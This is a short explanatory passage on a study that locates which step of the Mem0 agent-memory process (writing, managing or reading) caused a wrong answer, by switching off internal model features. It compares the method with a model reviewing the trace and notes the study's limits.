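Du recommended working out which step caused a wrong answer. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, tried to identify the step from activity inside the model. They divided Mem0's process into writing (extracting facts from a conversation), managing (adding, updating or deleting entries) and reading (answering from retrieved facts). In one failure, a very small model overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference about hiking.

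They first identified the internal features, which are patterns of activity in the model, that each step relies on. To diagnose a wrong answer, they repeated the reading step three times and switched off the features for a different step each time. They blamed the step whose features, when switched off, lowered the probability of the answer most. This was the right step in 76.2% of 193 failures by Qwen3 8B. A language model that read the whole trace was right in 73.1%, or about six fewer cases. The method did worse on a smaller model (57.1%) and a larger one (70.4%).

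The correct labels came partly from another model that agreed with human judges 79% to 84% of the time, so the scores are approximate. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which outside developers don't have for most commercial models. Those developers can instead log what each step reads and writes and have a person or another model review the log, which worked nearly as well in this test.
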